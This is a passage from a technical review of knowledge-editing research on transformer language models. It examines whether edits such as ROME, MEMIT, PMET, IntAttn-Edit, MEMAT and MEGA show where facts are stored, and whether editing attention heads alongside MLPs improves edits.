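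| Problem | Prompt | Aim of the edit | Largest gain from tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | clean | make New York more probable | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | clean | make the model give the answer it gives when noise obscures the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | clean | make Paris less probable | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | clean | make Paris more probable | 1.1 points |
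| Fact forcing | noise on the subject | make Paris more probable | 3.2 points |

The layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing helped most in fact forcing, which uses the same noisy prompt as tracing and has the same goal. Even there, tracing added 3.2 points with five-layer fine-tuning and 0.3 with ROME. Hase and colleagues found that always editing an early-to-middle layer would still work better than using tracing to choose the layer.

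The result for erasure is the most surprising, since removing "Paris" should be easiest where the model stores it. But these edits could write anything that lowered the probability of "Paris", so a layer that never held the fact could succeed by adding a signal against "Paris".

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them do. If so, an edit at one layer can override the information from the others. They admit that this would be odd, because swapping the layers of a trained transformer badly damages it. All their edits changed MLPs, so the experiments give little evidence about the choice between MLPs and attention heads. Edit sites chosen by their role in the recall mechanism might also do better than sites chosen by tracing.

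### How an edit can work in a layer that lacks the fact

ROME's update works just as well if the edited layer's old output $Wk_*$ is zero. It requires only that the key distinguish the subject and that later layers respond to the new value. Both conditions should hold for many of the MLPs after the point where the model has assembled the subject's name and before the heads that read it.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found a related effect in activation patching, which copies all or part of an activation from one prompt to another (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*). Suppose an MLP's intermediate activation has two coordinates. The output matrix, $W_{\text{out}} = (0\;\;1)$, ignores the first and turns the second into "New York". The activation is $(-1,0)$ for the Eiffel Tower and $(1,0)$ for the Statue of Liberty, so the layer writes nothing about New York for either landmark.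 Copying the statue's whole activation to the tower does not change the layer's output.

Now copy only the part that lies along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations differ by $\sqrt{2}$ in that direction, so the tower's activation becomes

$$(-1,0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0,1),$$

and the layer writes one unit of "New York". The first coordinate distinguishes the landmarks but has no effect on the output. The second can affect the output but is normally silent. The diagonal direction combines them and activates what Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

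They found such directions for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along them changed the model's answer, but the effect disappeared when they removed the part of each direction that $W_{\text{out}}$ maps to zero. Copying the entire MLP activation had a negligible effect, so the layer as a whole was not supplying the answer.

Makelov and colleagues also showed that a closely related intervention along a single direction approximates ROME well in layers 20 to 35. ROME usually edits layer 18 in this model, just outside that range. When they removed the part of the direction that $W_{\text{out}}$ ignores, the intervention's rewrite scores fell below 0.001. They do not object to such an edit, since its purpose is to change the model, but its success does not show that the layer stored the fact. They did not test whether the edits carried over to related facts, so edits in layers that do hold a fact could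 still carry over better.

### The best possible edit at random locations

A comparison between two sites is fair only if the edit at each is as good as it can be. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, applied this standard to truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had trained a small classifier on each head's output to separate true answers from false ones, then added a fixed vector to the output of each of the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. When Wang and Veitch repeated this, editing the selected heads worked far better than editing random sets of 16, which would normally count as strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

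But the classifiers and the added vectors came from the same activations, so the method may simply have suited the heads it selected. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for any chosen set of heads. The training data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Each training example paired a truthful answer $y^+$ with a false answer $y^-$ to the same question $x$, and the training minimized

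$$\sum_i \left[\log \frac{\pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)\,/\,\pi_0(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi(y_i^- \mid x_i)\,/\,\pi_0(y_i^- \mid x_i)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2,$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the edited one. The setting $\tau$ determines how far the edit should favor the truthful answer. At $\tau = 0.5$, the target is to multiply its odds against the false answer by $e$, or about 2.7.

To confine the edit to particular heads, they changed the residual stream after each attention layer to

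$$r' = r + \langle a, o\rangle \sum_h W_h b_h.$$

Here $o$ contains the outputs of all heads in the layer, and $W_h$ maps the output of head $h$ into the residual stream. Training adjusts $a$, which sets the strength of the edit for each input, and $b_h$, which sets what the edit adds through head $h$. For heads outside the chosen set, $b_h$ is zero.

For comparison, they also did a full alignment, training the output weights of all heads with the same objective. They scored each model's answers for both truthfulness and informativeness, so that a model could not do well by giving noncommittal answers. The best edit at the 16 selected heads performed about as well as full alignment, but so did the best edits at many random sets of 16. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five matched full alignment. None of the five had an accurate classifier. The originally selected heads'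 only remaining advantage was a slight one on multiple-choice questions.

The single-head result is a little less striking than it sounds, because the method confines $b$ to one head but not $a$. The edit therefore writes through one head, but its strength can depend on all 32 heads in the layer.

The results apply only partly to factual edits. Truthfulness affects answers to every kind of question, and an edit could improve it by changing the general style of answers. But an edit that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in New York while leaving the Louvre in Paris has to act where the activations identify the tower. Many random heads may lack that information, so the success rate of five in 24 is weak evidence of how many heads could carry a factual edit.

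The point about evidence does apply to facts. A site identified by localization can look special only because the editing method suits it, and a better edit at another site may work just as well. Meng and colleagues' attempt to edit attention mostly made the model repeat the new object, and it might have failed because the method didn't suit attention. Even a successful attention edit would not show that attention heads store facts.

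### Editing inside and outside a circuit

Ge and colleagues found that circuits in GPT-2 resist fine-tuning, which bears directly on whether a successful edit shows where a fact is held. They trained a mask to select the circuit of weights that GPT-2 needs to classify statements such as "A cat is a kind of animal" as true or false. They then fine-tuned either this circuit or the remaining weights to make the model give a false answer, for example that a cat is a kind of plant. They tested 198 facts, all with the relation "is a kind of".

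In the main comparison, the circuit and its complement each held half of the model's weights. Before editing, the circuit gave the true answers a higher probability than the complement did. After editing, the median probability of the new object was about 99% in the complement and 0.04% in the circuit. Random halves showed no such gap. With a circuit of only 5% of the weights, the medians were 91% and 0.01%, but the complement then had 19 times as many weights to adjust.

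Ge and colleagues take the circuit's resistance to editing as a sign that it stores the knowledge, and compare it to confirmation bias in people. If they are right, edits do carry information about where a fact is stored, but a successful edit suggests that the fact is stored elsewhere, and anyone who inferred location from ease of editing would have chosen the wrong half here.

Other explanations are possible. Ge and colleagues kept one half at zero while fine-tuning the other, so they were editing two damaged models. The edits worked best on the intact model. The same edits also worked poorly on the grammar-task circuit, so the difficulty may have more to do with how the mask selects weights than with these particular facts. The experiment also used only fine-tuning, and ROME might give different results.

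### Several computation paths for one fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers must process a subject before the model can answer. They studied LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each model, they used 2,000 CounterFact prompts with single-token answers that the model predicted correctly.

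Their first procedure, locking, finds the layer at which the subject needs no further processing. For example, the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" has the answer "German". The experimenters copy the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after a given layer into all later layers, so they stop changing. The rest of the model runs normally and can still read them. The endpoint is the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German". It averaged 4.61 in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen, although some facts needed 15 or even 20 layers.

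The second procedure, isolating, tests which layers before the endpoint are necessary. It uses a second prompt with the same relation but a different subject, such as Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". To test whether layers 4 and 8 are enough, the experimenters feed Merkel's initial embeddings straight into layer 4, and layer 4's output straight into layer 8. The other layers up to layer 8 receive the vectors for Gates at the subject's position. If the model still answers "German", it did not need the other layers to process Merkel.

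Hochman and colleagues built each path by repeatedly jumping to the highest layer that kept the answer correct. The paths usually contained several layers, and 33.1% of those in LLaMA and 78.6% in Qwen skipped at least one layer. When they repeated the search without the early endpoint, letting paths finish anywhere in the model, they found a second path for most facts.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
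|---|---|---|
| Average endpoint of the main path | layer 4.61 | layer 7.97 |
| Average length of the main path, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average endpoint of the alternative path | layer 13.93 | layer 18.06 |
| Average length of the alternative path, counting the embedding | 9.47 | 10.47 |

For about a third of the prompts in each model, joining the early part of the main path to the late part of the alternative also produced the right answer. The search was limited to two paths per fact and did not try every combination of layers, so there are probably more paths.

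Hochman and colleagues think these results may explain why an edit can work away from where a fact is stored. A subject's vector goes through several necessary transformations, and changing any of them can change the answer. For example, layer 4 might put Merkel's vector into a form that layer 8 needs to look up her language. Editing layer 4 could then change "German" to another language even though layer 8 holds the fact.

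They did not test this explanation by making edits, and it applies only to edits to layers that are necessary for the fact. Hase and colleagues found that ROME worked at almost every layer they tried in GPT-J. If GPT-J resembles the newer models, many of those layers were not necessary, and dormant pathways better explain why edits to them worked.

Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the alternative paths may play no part in recall when nobody intervenes, and that they could be remnants of training. The depth of these paths also depends on the procedure. When the skipped layers received frozen vectors for Merkel instead of vectors for Gates, the average endpoint of the alternative paths moved from 13.93 to 17.73 in LLaMA and from 18.06 to 20.87 in Qwen, while the main paths barely changed.

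Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts across several layers. Their experiments show directly that several layers take part in the computation, but some of these may only prepare the subject's vector for a lookup elsewhere. Each step in a path is a whole layer, with both attention and MLP, so the paths do not show which of the two supplied the fact.

### Control without storage

Defenders of editing can reply that a successful edit still shows where a fact can be controlled, which is all that someone correcting a model needs to know. A layer that works well for editing one fact also seems to work well for most others. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts at every layer with a variant of ROME and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for all facts. On CounterFact, the single layer achieved 98.7% efficacy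 in GPT-2 XL, 99.95% in LLaMA-2-7B and 100% in Gemma-3-12B, while choosing a layer for each fact gave 100% in all three. The gap was wider on a dataset of biographies, where efficacy in GPT-2 XL was 82.6% with the single layer and 89.0% with a layer chosen for each fact.

The best layers varied between models but were largely the same across datasets. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' regressions, in which edit success depended much more on the layer than on where tracing located the fact. Edits meant to carry over to another language may be an exception. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026), the best layer for carrying an English edit over to Hindi ranged from 4 to 24 across 82 facts, though layers were chosen by a geometric measure of mismatch rather than by edit success.

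Causal tracing helps somewhat in finding where to edit. Datta and colleagues found that it chose better layers than random selection did, but worse ones than their own method, which compares the gradients for the old and new answers at each layer. Park and Jo found that the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the region that tracing identified, so they chose layers by trying them. Tracing was a better guide to which token to edit, since the last subject token, which it identified, was also the best place to edit.

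A component can control an answer without storing the fact behind it. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reexamines "knowledge neurons", MLP neurons that an earlier gradient-based method had identified as storing particular facts. Across 20 prompts, an average of 7.3 of the top 20 neurons came from the same group of 27, out of 3,072 in the layer. Several of those 27 appeared for nearly every prompt, whatever the fact. Switching off the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. The probability should have fallen if those neurons stored the fact. The paper compares them to highway signs, which direct traffic without containing the destinations.

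An edit may also control something narrower than a fact. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed that the same methods can edit grammar, such as the choice between "this" and "these". ROME's factual edits also failed two tests of meaning. An edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada should also change the model's answer for Canada's capital to Rome, and an edit that changes what a dentist treats should hold for both "toothache" and "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use that do not amount to knowledge. But their results do not show that the facts are stored elsewhere, because MLPs could store each direction or wording of a fact separately, along with grammatical patterns.

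### What would count as evidence of location

One way to make the argument stronger is to check the locating method without using edits. Ju, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *KLoB*, propose a benchmark with three such checks. A method should select similar weights for different wordings of one fact. It should select more similar weights for a fact and a chain of facts that includes it than for unrelated facts. And it should score weights more evenly when the input is a string of random words. For the first two checks, the benchmark compares the overlap between the selected weights with their average overlap across all examples:

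$$\text{RSim} = \max\left(\frac{\text{Sim}_{\text{same}} - \text{Sim}_{\text{all}}}{1 - \text{Sim}_{\text{all}}},\; 0\right)$$

If the weights selected for three wordings of the Eiffel Tower's location overlap by 40%, and the average overlap is 20%, the score is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The benchmark assumes that each fact occupies a small set of weights, so a low score could mean either that the method is poor or that facts are not local.

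A successful edit needs to be compared with edits at other locations. Wang and Veitch note that a successful edit shows, by definition, that the behavior can be changed at that location. Showing that the location is necessary or unique takes much more. At a minimum, the best edit there should clearly outperform equally large and equally well-optimized edits elsewhere. For facts, the comparison should include paraphrase generalization and specificity as well as efficacy, because ROME's efficacy is close to its maximum at most layers.

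The evidence would be stronger if each fact were easier to edit at the layer where tracing places it. Suppose tracing places the fact about the Eiffel Tower's location in layer 5 and the one about the Louvre's in layer 17. If the first is easier to edit at layer 5 and the second at layer 17, the difference cannot be due to one layer being easier to edit in general. Hase and colleagues' regressions would have detected a consistent pattern of this kind, but they showed almost none.

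A narrower version of the zeroing control proposed for mask reversals would test storage more directly than installing a new answer. It would delete only what the layer's matrix returns for the tower's key, without overriding the other layers or adding a signal against "Paris". If the model could then no longer output the tower's location but still output its architect and the location of the Louvre correctly, the layer must have supplied something specific to that fact. If the model still output "Paris", the experimenter would have to block the alternative paths before concluding that the layer had never held the fact.

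## Whether editing attention together with MLPs gives better edits

Changing attention along with the MLPs might produce better edits, even if a successful edit is weak evidence of where a model stores a fact. Most editing methods don't do this. *DOW-KE* and *MuEdit*, both from the second half of 2026, still treat the MLP output matrix as the memory to rewrite. Of the few methods that involve attention, some change the attention weights, some the output of selected heads, and others the activations while the model runs.

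### Applying the MLP update to an attention matrix

An attention module ends in an output matrix much like the MLP's. At token $i$, this matrix maps the heads' weighted averages, joined into one long vector $u_i$, into the residual stream:

$$a_i = W_O\, u_i$$

MEMIT's least-squares formula applies unchanged to $W_O$, with $u_i$ as the key and $a_i$ as the value. At "Tower", the key is whatever the heads have gathered from "Eiffel", "Tower" itself and any earlier text.

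Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PMET*, tried this and decided against it. Their starting point was a complaint about MEMIT, which searches for a target vector for the whole residual stream and then makes the MLPs supply the entire change. The residual stream also carries attention outputs, so they suspected that the MLPs were learning information that did not belong to them. Searching over the MLP output alone sometimes failed to produce the new object, however. Their method, PMET, therefore adds one trial vector to the attention output and another to the MLP output at the highest edited layer:

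$$a \to a + \delta_a, \qquad m \to m + \delta_m$$

Gradient descent adjusts both until the model gives the new object. PMET then discards $\delta_a$ and fits the MLP weights to $m + \delta_m$.

To justify leaving attention weights unchanged, Li and colleagues ran 1,209 factual statements through GPT-J and compared the vectors entering and leaving each module at the final token. After layer 15, the MLP outputs settled into a stable direction, while the attention outputs kept changing. They concluded that attention holds general patterns for extracting knowledge, which should not need to change when a new fact is added. This is weak evidence, because an output can vary with its input whatever the weights contain. The comparison was also made at the final token, whereas PMET edits at the last subject token.

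Attention plays a smaller role in the search than it seems to. The two models Li and colleagues edited, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, run attention and the MLP in parallel, so the layers above receive only the sum $\delta_a + \delta_m$. A single trial vector could reach the same sum, apart from a limit on each vector's length. Both vectors also receive the same gradient, so if they start equal, they stay equal until one reaches its limit, and the edit writes only about half of the change that produced the new object into the MLP weights. PMET partly compensates by giving the lower layers larger shares. Layer 3 of GPT-J gets $1/\sqrt{6}$, or 41%, of the change, compared with one sixth in MEMIT.

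The ablations show how much each choice matters. These are the scores after 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| PMET | 99.5 | 92.8 | 71.4 |
| PMET without $\delta_a$ in the search | 98.9 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| PMET that also rewrites attention weights | 99.5 | 93.5 | 68.6 |
| PMET with MEMIT's shares per layer | 96.7 | 78.4 | 77.3 |

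PMET's lead over MEMIT on paraphrases depends mostly on the larger shares. Including attention in the search added 3.8 points here, but at 1,000 and 5,623 edits it slightly lowered the paraphrase score.

Rewriting the attention weights as well gained 0.7 points on paraphrases and lost 2.8 on neighborhood prompts. At 5,623 edits it gained 1.5 and lost 3.4. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra update strengthens the extraction of similar facts but damages the patterns that other facts need. That is plausible, but any additional change to the model might do the same. The trade-off was worse than for other ways of strengthening an edit. Switching from MEMIT's shares to PMET's gained 14.4 points on paraphrases and lost 5.9, though the last few points before the ceiling are probably the hardest to gain. The ablation also kept the settings of the main experiments, including the weight $\lambda$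 on existing knowledge, and a value that suits MLP keys may not suit attention keys.

### Splitting the update between attention and MLPs

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*. They argue that editing only the most important modules leaves outdated knowledge in the others. Their method, IntAttn-Edit, edits the output matrices of both attention and MLP modules, dividing the change according to how much each contributes to recall.

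They estimated the contributions by causal tracing. In Qwen2.5-7B, over 1,000 prompts, restoring MLP outputs had strong effects in the middle layers at the last subject token. Restoring attention had strong effects in roughly layers 1 to 5, at the middle and last subject tokens. This agrees with the other evidence of early attention in Qwen models. To score a layer $\ell$, they measured how much of the gap between the right answer's logit and that of a frequent wrong answer came back:

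$$\text{LD}^{(\ell)} = \frac{\text{gap}_{\text{restored}} - \text{gap}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{gap}_{\text{clean}} - \text{gap}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the gap is 6 in the clean run, 1 in the corrupted run and 2 after restoring a layer, that layer scores 0.2. The balance factor is attention's share of the total:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{\ell \in \text{attn}} \text{LD}^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell \in \text{MLP}} \text{LD}^{(\ell)} + \sum_{\ell \in \text{attn}} \text{LD}^{(\ell)}}$$

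Attention scores that sum to 1.2 and MLP scores that sum to 2.8 would give $\alpha = 0.3$. IntAttn-Edit computes a least-squares update $\Delta$ for each matrix and scales it:

$$\hat W_{\text{MLP}} = W_{\text{MLP}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{MLP}}, \qquad \hat W_{O} = W_{O} + \alpha\,\Delta_{O}$$

The factor was 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 for Mistral-7B. The method edited MLP layers 4 to 8 in both models. It edited attention layers 2 to 4 in Qwen and 3 to 6 in Mistral.

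These layers belong to early subject attention, so IntAttn-Edit tests whether an edit should cover more of the process that builds the subject's vector. It provides no evidence about editing extraction heads. The balance factor treats every effect of restoring attention as storage, although early attention may only prepare the subject's vector for the MLPs. Adding up the effects of single layers can also count the same information more than once as it passes from layer to layer.

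Liu, Wang and colleagues compared IntAttn-Edit with MEMIT in batches of 100, 300 and 500 edits, using zsRE and WikiData counterfact, a second dataset of false edits. Each cell below gives IntAttn-Edit's score at 500 edits, followed by MEMIT's.

| Dataset and model | Edited questions | Related questions | Unrelated answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, Qwen2.5-7B | 92.10 / 91.06 | 56.32 / 54.74 | 34.44 / 32.53 |
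| zsRE, Mistral-7B | 86.15 / 83.58 | 55.42 / 54.22 | 34.40 / 32.76 |
| WikiData counterfact, Mistral-7B | 77.81 / 72.16 | 45.96 / 43.12 | 35.93 / 32.75 |

IntAttn-Edit was ahead in every cell, but the results have no error bars. On zsRE with Qwen, its lead of about one point is roughly five edits out of 500. If each edit is scored as right or wrong, the standard error of either score is about 1.2 points, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. The 5.65-point lead on Mistral is about twice the standard error of the difference, so it is less likely to be chance. Scoring both methods on the same edits should reduce the noise, but results could also vary between batches because edits made together interfere with one another. IntAttn-Edit was also not always ahead of other methods. On Qwen with 300 zsRE edits, it scored 93.96 on the edited questions, while AlphaEdit scored 94.98.

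IntAttn-Edit preserved more unrelated answers than MEMIT, while PMET's ablation lost specificity when it also updated attention. PMET's ablation added the attention update to the full MLP update, whereas IntAttn-Edit weakens the MLP update when it adds one to attention. If two matrices are updated toward the same change and have keys of equal length, splitting the change 70–30 reduces the total squared size of the updates to $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$ of what one matrix would need. Splitting the change between two MLP layers would do the same. IntAttn-Edit's better preservation could therefore come from splitting the change, regardless of which kind of module receives it.

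IntAttn-Edit's lead on WikiData counterfact with Mistral also grew with batch size, from 2.3 points at 100 edits to 5.7 at 500. Extra room to store new associations would explain this, since IntAttn-Edit rewrites four more matrices than an MLP-only edit of the same five layers. Gupta and colleagues found that spreading large batches over more MLP layers had a similar benefit in the GPT models.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ on zsRE. Scores on edited and related questions were highest at moderate values. Giving attention more weight preserved unrelated answers slightly better but made the edit less effective. However, raising $\alpha$ weakens the MLP update and strengthens the attention update at the same time, so it is unclear from these curves which change helped.

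IntAttn-Edit describes itself as the first method to update the parameters of both the attention and MLP modules. Two years earlier, PMET's ablation had applied the same kind of least-squares update to both output matrices, although Li and colleagues rejected it as a method. IntAttn-Edit differs in that it tries to divide the update between the modules according to their measured contributions.

### Adding fixed corrections to selected heads

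A much smaller change to attention can also improve an MLP edit. Tamayo, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025) introduced MEMAT in *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers*. This method first runs MEMIT and then adjusts a few attention heads. They tested it on Åguila-7B, a model for English and Catalan, using 11,229 CounterFact facts translated into Catalan.

After the MEMIT edits, the experimenters ran the model on sentences ending in either the original or the new object. For each head, they trained a small classifier to use the head's output at the last token to predict which of the two objects the sentence ended in. They used only facts for which the edit had carried over to the language of the test sentences. The best classifiers were 78% to 82% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. MEMAT keeps the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. When the experimenters compared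 keeping 8, 16, 32 and 48 heads, 16 worked best on most measures.

It then learns one correction $\omega_h$ for each selected head $h$ and adds it to the head's output $u_h$. Training minimizes

$$\frac{\lambda_\omega}{16}\sum_{h}\left(\frac{\|\omega_h\|}{\|u_h\|}\right)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P(o^* \mid x_j + p) + D_{\text{KL}}.$$

The first term keeps the corrections short, and the second raises the probability of the new object $o^*$ after the prompt $p$ with random prefixes $x_j$. The third is the same safeguard as in ROME's search. MEMIT took three GPU hours for 1,000 facts, and training the corrections took another 25 minutes.

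The table gives results after 1,000 edits in Catalan. "Lead" is the new object's average probability minus the original object's, in percentage points. For the last column, Tamayo and colleagues learned the corrections on one set of facts and reused them after MEMIT had edited a different set.

| Test | Unedited | MEMIT | MEMAT | MEMAT, reused corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan paraphrases | 31.6 | 88.3 | 89.6 | 90.1 |
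| English paraphrases | 30.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 | 85.7 |
| Lead on Catalan paraphrases | −6.2 | 40.4 | 47.9 | 51.1 |
| Lead on English paraphrases | −5.5 | 22.2 | 27.8 | 31.6 |
| English neighborhood | 73.9 | 71.8 | 72.7 | 73.7 |

MEMAT raised the plain paraphrase scores by only one or two points, with 95% intervals of about ±1 point. The leads improved by far more than uncertainty of that size could explain. MEMAT therefore rarely changed which object the model favored, but it made the model more confident in the new one.

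The corrections helped in both languages but did not close the gap between them. That gap depends on the MLP edit, which responds to the subject's key. MEMIT's edits carried over much less well between English and Catalan when the subject's name had different tokens in the two languages.

The corrections worked about as well on facts that had not been used to find them, and when Tamayo and colleagues reused one set after batches of up to 10,000 edits, the corrected model outperformed MEMIT throughout. One would expect this from the method's design, because each correction is a fixed vector that the head adds whatever the prompt. It cannot supply New York for the Eiffel Tower and a different city for the Louvre, so the individual facts must come from the MLP edits.

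Tamayo and colleagues interpret the result as a better understanding of the inserted facts. But the corrections also improved answers about unedited facts. With edits and corrections in English, the model's top answer was the true object on 13.8% of neighborhood prompts (14.8% with reused corrections), compared with 9.6% after MEMIT alone and 9.8% in the unedited model. The corrections may simply make the model more likely to complete such sentences with a specific name. Adding them to the unedited model would show how much of the gain depends on editing. Another useful control would be to train corrections equally well for 16 random heads, since Wang and Veitch found that random heads often did as well as selected ones for truthfulness.

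The same experiments also tested PMET. On Catalan paraphrases it scored 81.3, seven points below MEMIT, although it preserved neighboring facts better (74.3 against 70.5). Its advantage in GPT-J therefore did not hold in this model, even after Tamayo and colleagues tuned the learning rates of both methods.

### Steering attention while the model runs

MEGA, which Cao and colleagues based on their post-edit attribution, leaves all weights unchanged. It intervenes at the final token in the middle and late layers, much closer to the extraction step than IntAttn-Edit does. Its design comes from *SAKE* (2025), which learns to turn the activations for an old answer into those for a new one. SAKE intervenes only in the last layer, while MEGA intervenes in a range of layers, such as 15 to 40 in GPT-2 XL and 13 to 31 in LLaMA-2-7B.

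For each edit, the experimenters collect activations for prompts that lead to the original answer and for prompts that lead to the new one. They compress the activations to 512 dimensions and fit a map $m(h) = Ah + b$ that carries the first cloud of points onto the second. In one dimension, this amounts to matching the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of the two clouds:

$$m(h) = \mu_{\text{new}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{old}}}\,(h - \mu_{\text{old}})$$

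If the old activations average 1 with a spread of 1, and the new ones average 5 with a spread of 2, an activation of 1.5 maps to 6. When the model runs, MEGA changes the attention output so that adding it to the residual stream gives the mapped vector.

This map would push every prompt towards New York, so a scope detector determines when to apply it. The detector measures the distance between the incoming prompt and the edit's prompts. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the model runs without the edit.

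On 120 CounterFact edits, each made separately, MEGA improved paraphrase generalization over ROME from 0.80 to 0.93 in GPT-2 XL and from 0.81 to 0.91 in LLaMA-2-7B. It also kept the new answer when the prompt went on to dispute it. With one such prompt in LLaMA-2-7B, MEGA kept the new answer every time, while ROME kept it 3% of the time. On the RippleEdits subset of well-known entities, MEGA averaged 0.50 in GPT-2 XL, above ROME's 0.40, but 0.42 in LLaMA-2-7B, below ROME's 0.50 and MEMIT's 0.48.

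Part of MEGA's success on paraphrases may come from its training data. MEGA learns each map from many rewordings of the edited prompt, whereas ROME uses one wording with random text in front. For RippleEdits, Cao and colleagues gave MEGA 100 paraphrases of each edit and ten prompts about its logical implications. An MLP edit fitted to the same prompts might also generalize better.

The detector seems to determine most of MEGA's specificity. In LLaMA-2-7B, specificity was 0.888 whether Cao and colleagues steered attention, MLPs or the residual stream, and in both ranges of layers they tried on CounterFact. This was true even of MLP steering over layers 13 to 31, which never produced the new answer. Most likely, the detector wrongly admitted about 11% of the unrelated prompts, and MEGA left the model unchanged on the rest. The paraphrase score in GPT-2 XL shows a similar ceiling, with exactly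 0.925 in several configurations, perhaps because the detector rejected the remaining paraphrases. ROME has no detector, so comparing its specificity with MEGA's partly measures the effect of having one.

Cao and colleagues' ablations support intervening after the early layers, and MLP steering at the final token almost always failed. The evidence for attention in particular is weaker. In GPT-2 XL, over layers 15 to 40, steering the attention output alone gave a paraphrase score of 0.79, while steering the residual stream alone gave 0.89. The full method scored 0.93, but it uses attention only as a means of controlling the residual stream. A residual-stream intervention at the final token can write the new object regardless of which module normally supplies it.

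### Why a head is harder to edit than an MLP

None of these methods installs a fact by rewriting the weights of an extraction head. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, tried a simpler version of that task, directly editing individual components of a 12-layer model built like GPT-2 small so that it would output word B after word A. In an MLP, Oskin took one almost inactive neuron and set its input weights to the average vector for A at that layer and its output weights to the direction that raises B's score. In attention, Oskin wrote the same two directions into one channel, which consists of one coordinate of a head's value vector and the output weights for that coordinate.

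In the MLP, the edit moved B from rank 578 to rank 1 after A and raised the model's loss on ordinary text by 0.25%. An edit in the attention channel needed eight times the strength to put B first, and it raised the loss by about 10%. Oskin counted an edit as successful if B reached the top ten after A without rising elsewhere and the loss grew by less than 10%. By this standard, 32% of the MLP edits succeeded, compared with 10% of the attention edits.

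The difference arises because a head averages values across tokens. An MLP at "Tower" reads only the vector at "Tower", so a neuron that responds to it with a value of 1 writes at full strength. Now suppose an editor changes a head so that its value is 1 at "Tower" and 0 elsewhere. If the head at "in" spreads its attention evenly over the five words of "Eiffel Tower is located in", it receives only 0.2. Making the value five times larger restores full strength at "in", but the larger value also reaches every other token that attends to "Tower", including those where the new object does not belong.

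Oskin measured this dilution directly. An edited channel gathered an average of 0.38 at A and −0.06 where A was absent, a contrast about a third as large as an MLP neuron's. Some heads mostly read their own position, and the dilution was smaller when the edit was written into the head that picked up A most sharply. In a separate set of trials, choosing that head raised the share of edits that worked and stayed local from 1% to 8%.

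The other remedy is to change where the head looks. Oskin added a term to the score that determines how much token $i$ attends to token $j$:

$$s_{ij} \to s_{ij} + \kappa\,(w \cdot z_i)(k_C \cdot z_j)$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the vectors that the head reads at the two tokens, $k_C$ detects a chosen word C, and $w$ determines which tokens should attend to it. In the Eiffel Tower example, adding 3 to the score for "Tower" would raise its attention weight from 0.20 to about 0.83, so its value would be diluted only slightly. The strength $\kappa$ has to suit the individual head because existing scores differ by orders of magnitude between heads, and a setting that barely affects one head can make another attend only to C.

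With both changes in place, an edit can depend on a word elsewhere in the text, which an MLP alone cannot achieve. In one example, Oskin made a head in layer 8 mark the places where "did" occurred and installed a neuron in layer 10 that responds to the mark by promoting "good". At the marked positions "good" rose from rank 920 to rank 3, while elsewhere it moved from 1,751 to 1,816. Oskin tested 24 combinations of words, and for 54% of them at least one setting brought the target into the top ten within the 10% loss limit.

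The experiments tested associations between common words in a small model, so the success rates may not apply to facts in larger ones. The averaging problem should occur in any transformer, because it follows from how attention works. It takes a different form in IntAttn-Edit, which fits the whole output matrix to the average at the subject, so the new value need not be weak. But that average changes with the text before the subject, so an edit fitted to one context may work less well in another.

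### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The existing results cannot be ranked against one another, because the methods change different things in different places:

| Method | Change to attention | Where | Edits made together |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMET's ablation | output matrices | early layers | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| IntAttn-Edit | output matrices | early layers | 100 to 500 |
| MEMAT | a fixed vector in each of 16 heads | heads chosen by classifier | up to 10,000 |
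| MEGA | outputs, while the model runs | middle and late layers | 1 |

A test of IntAttn-Edit's central claim would compare two extensions of the same MLP edit. One version would also edit attention matrices, and the other would also edit an equal number of MLP weights in neighboring layers. If the attention version did better on paraphrases and unrelated facts, extra capacity could not explain the difference. A third version would multiply the MLP update by $1-\alpha$ and edit nothing else, to show how much of the improved preservation comes from the smaller update. Each version would need its own tuning, including the weight given to preserving existing knowledge.

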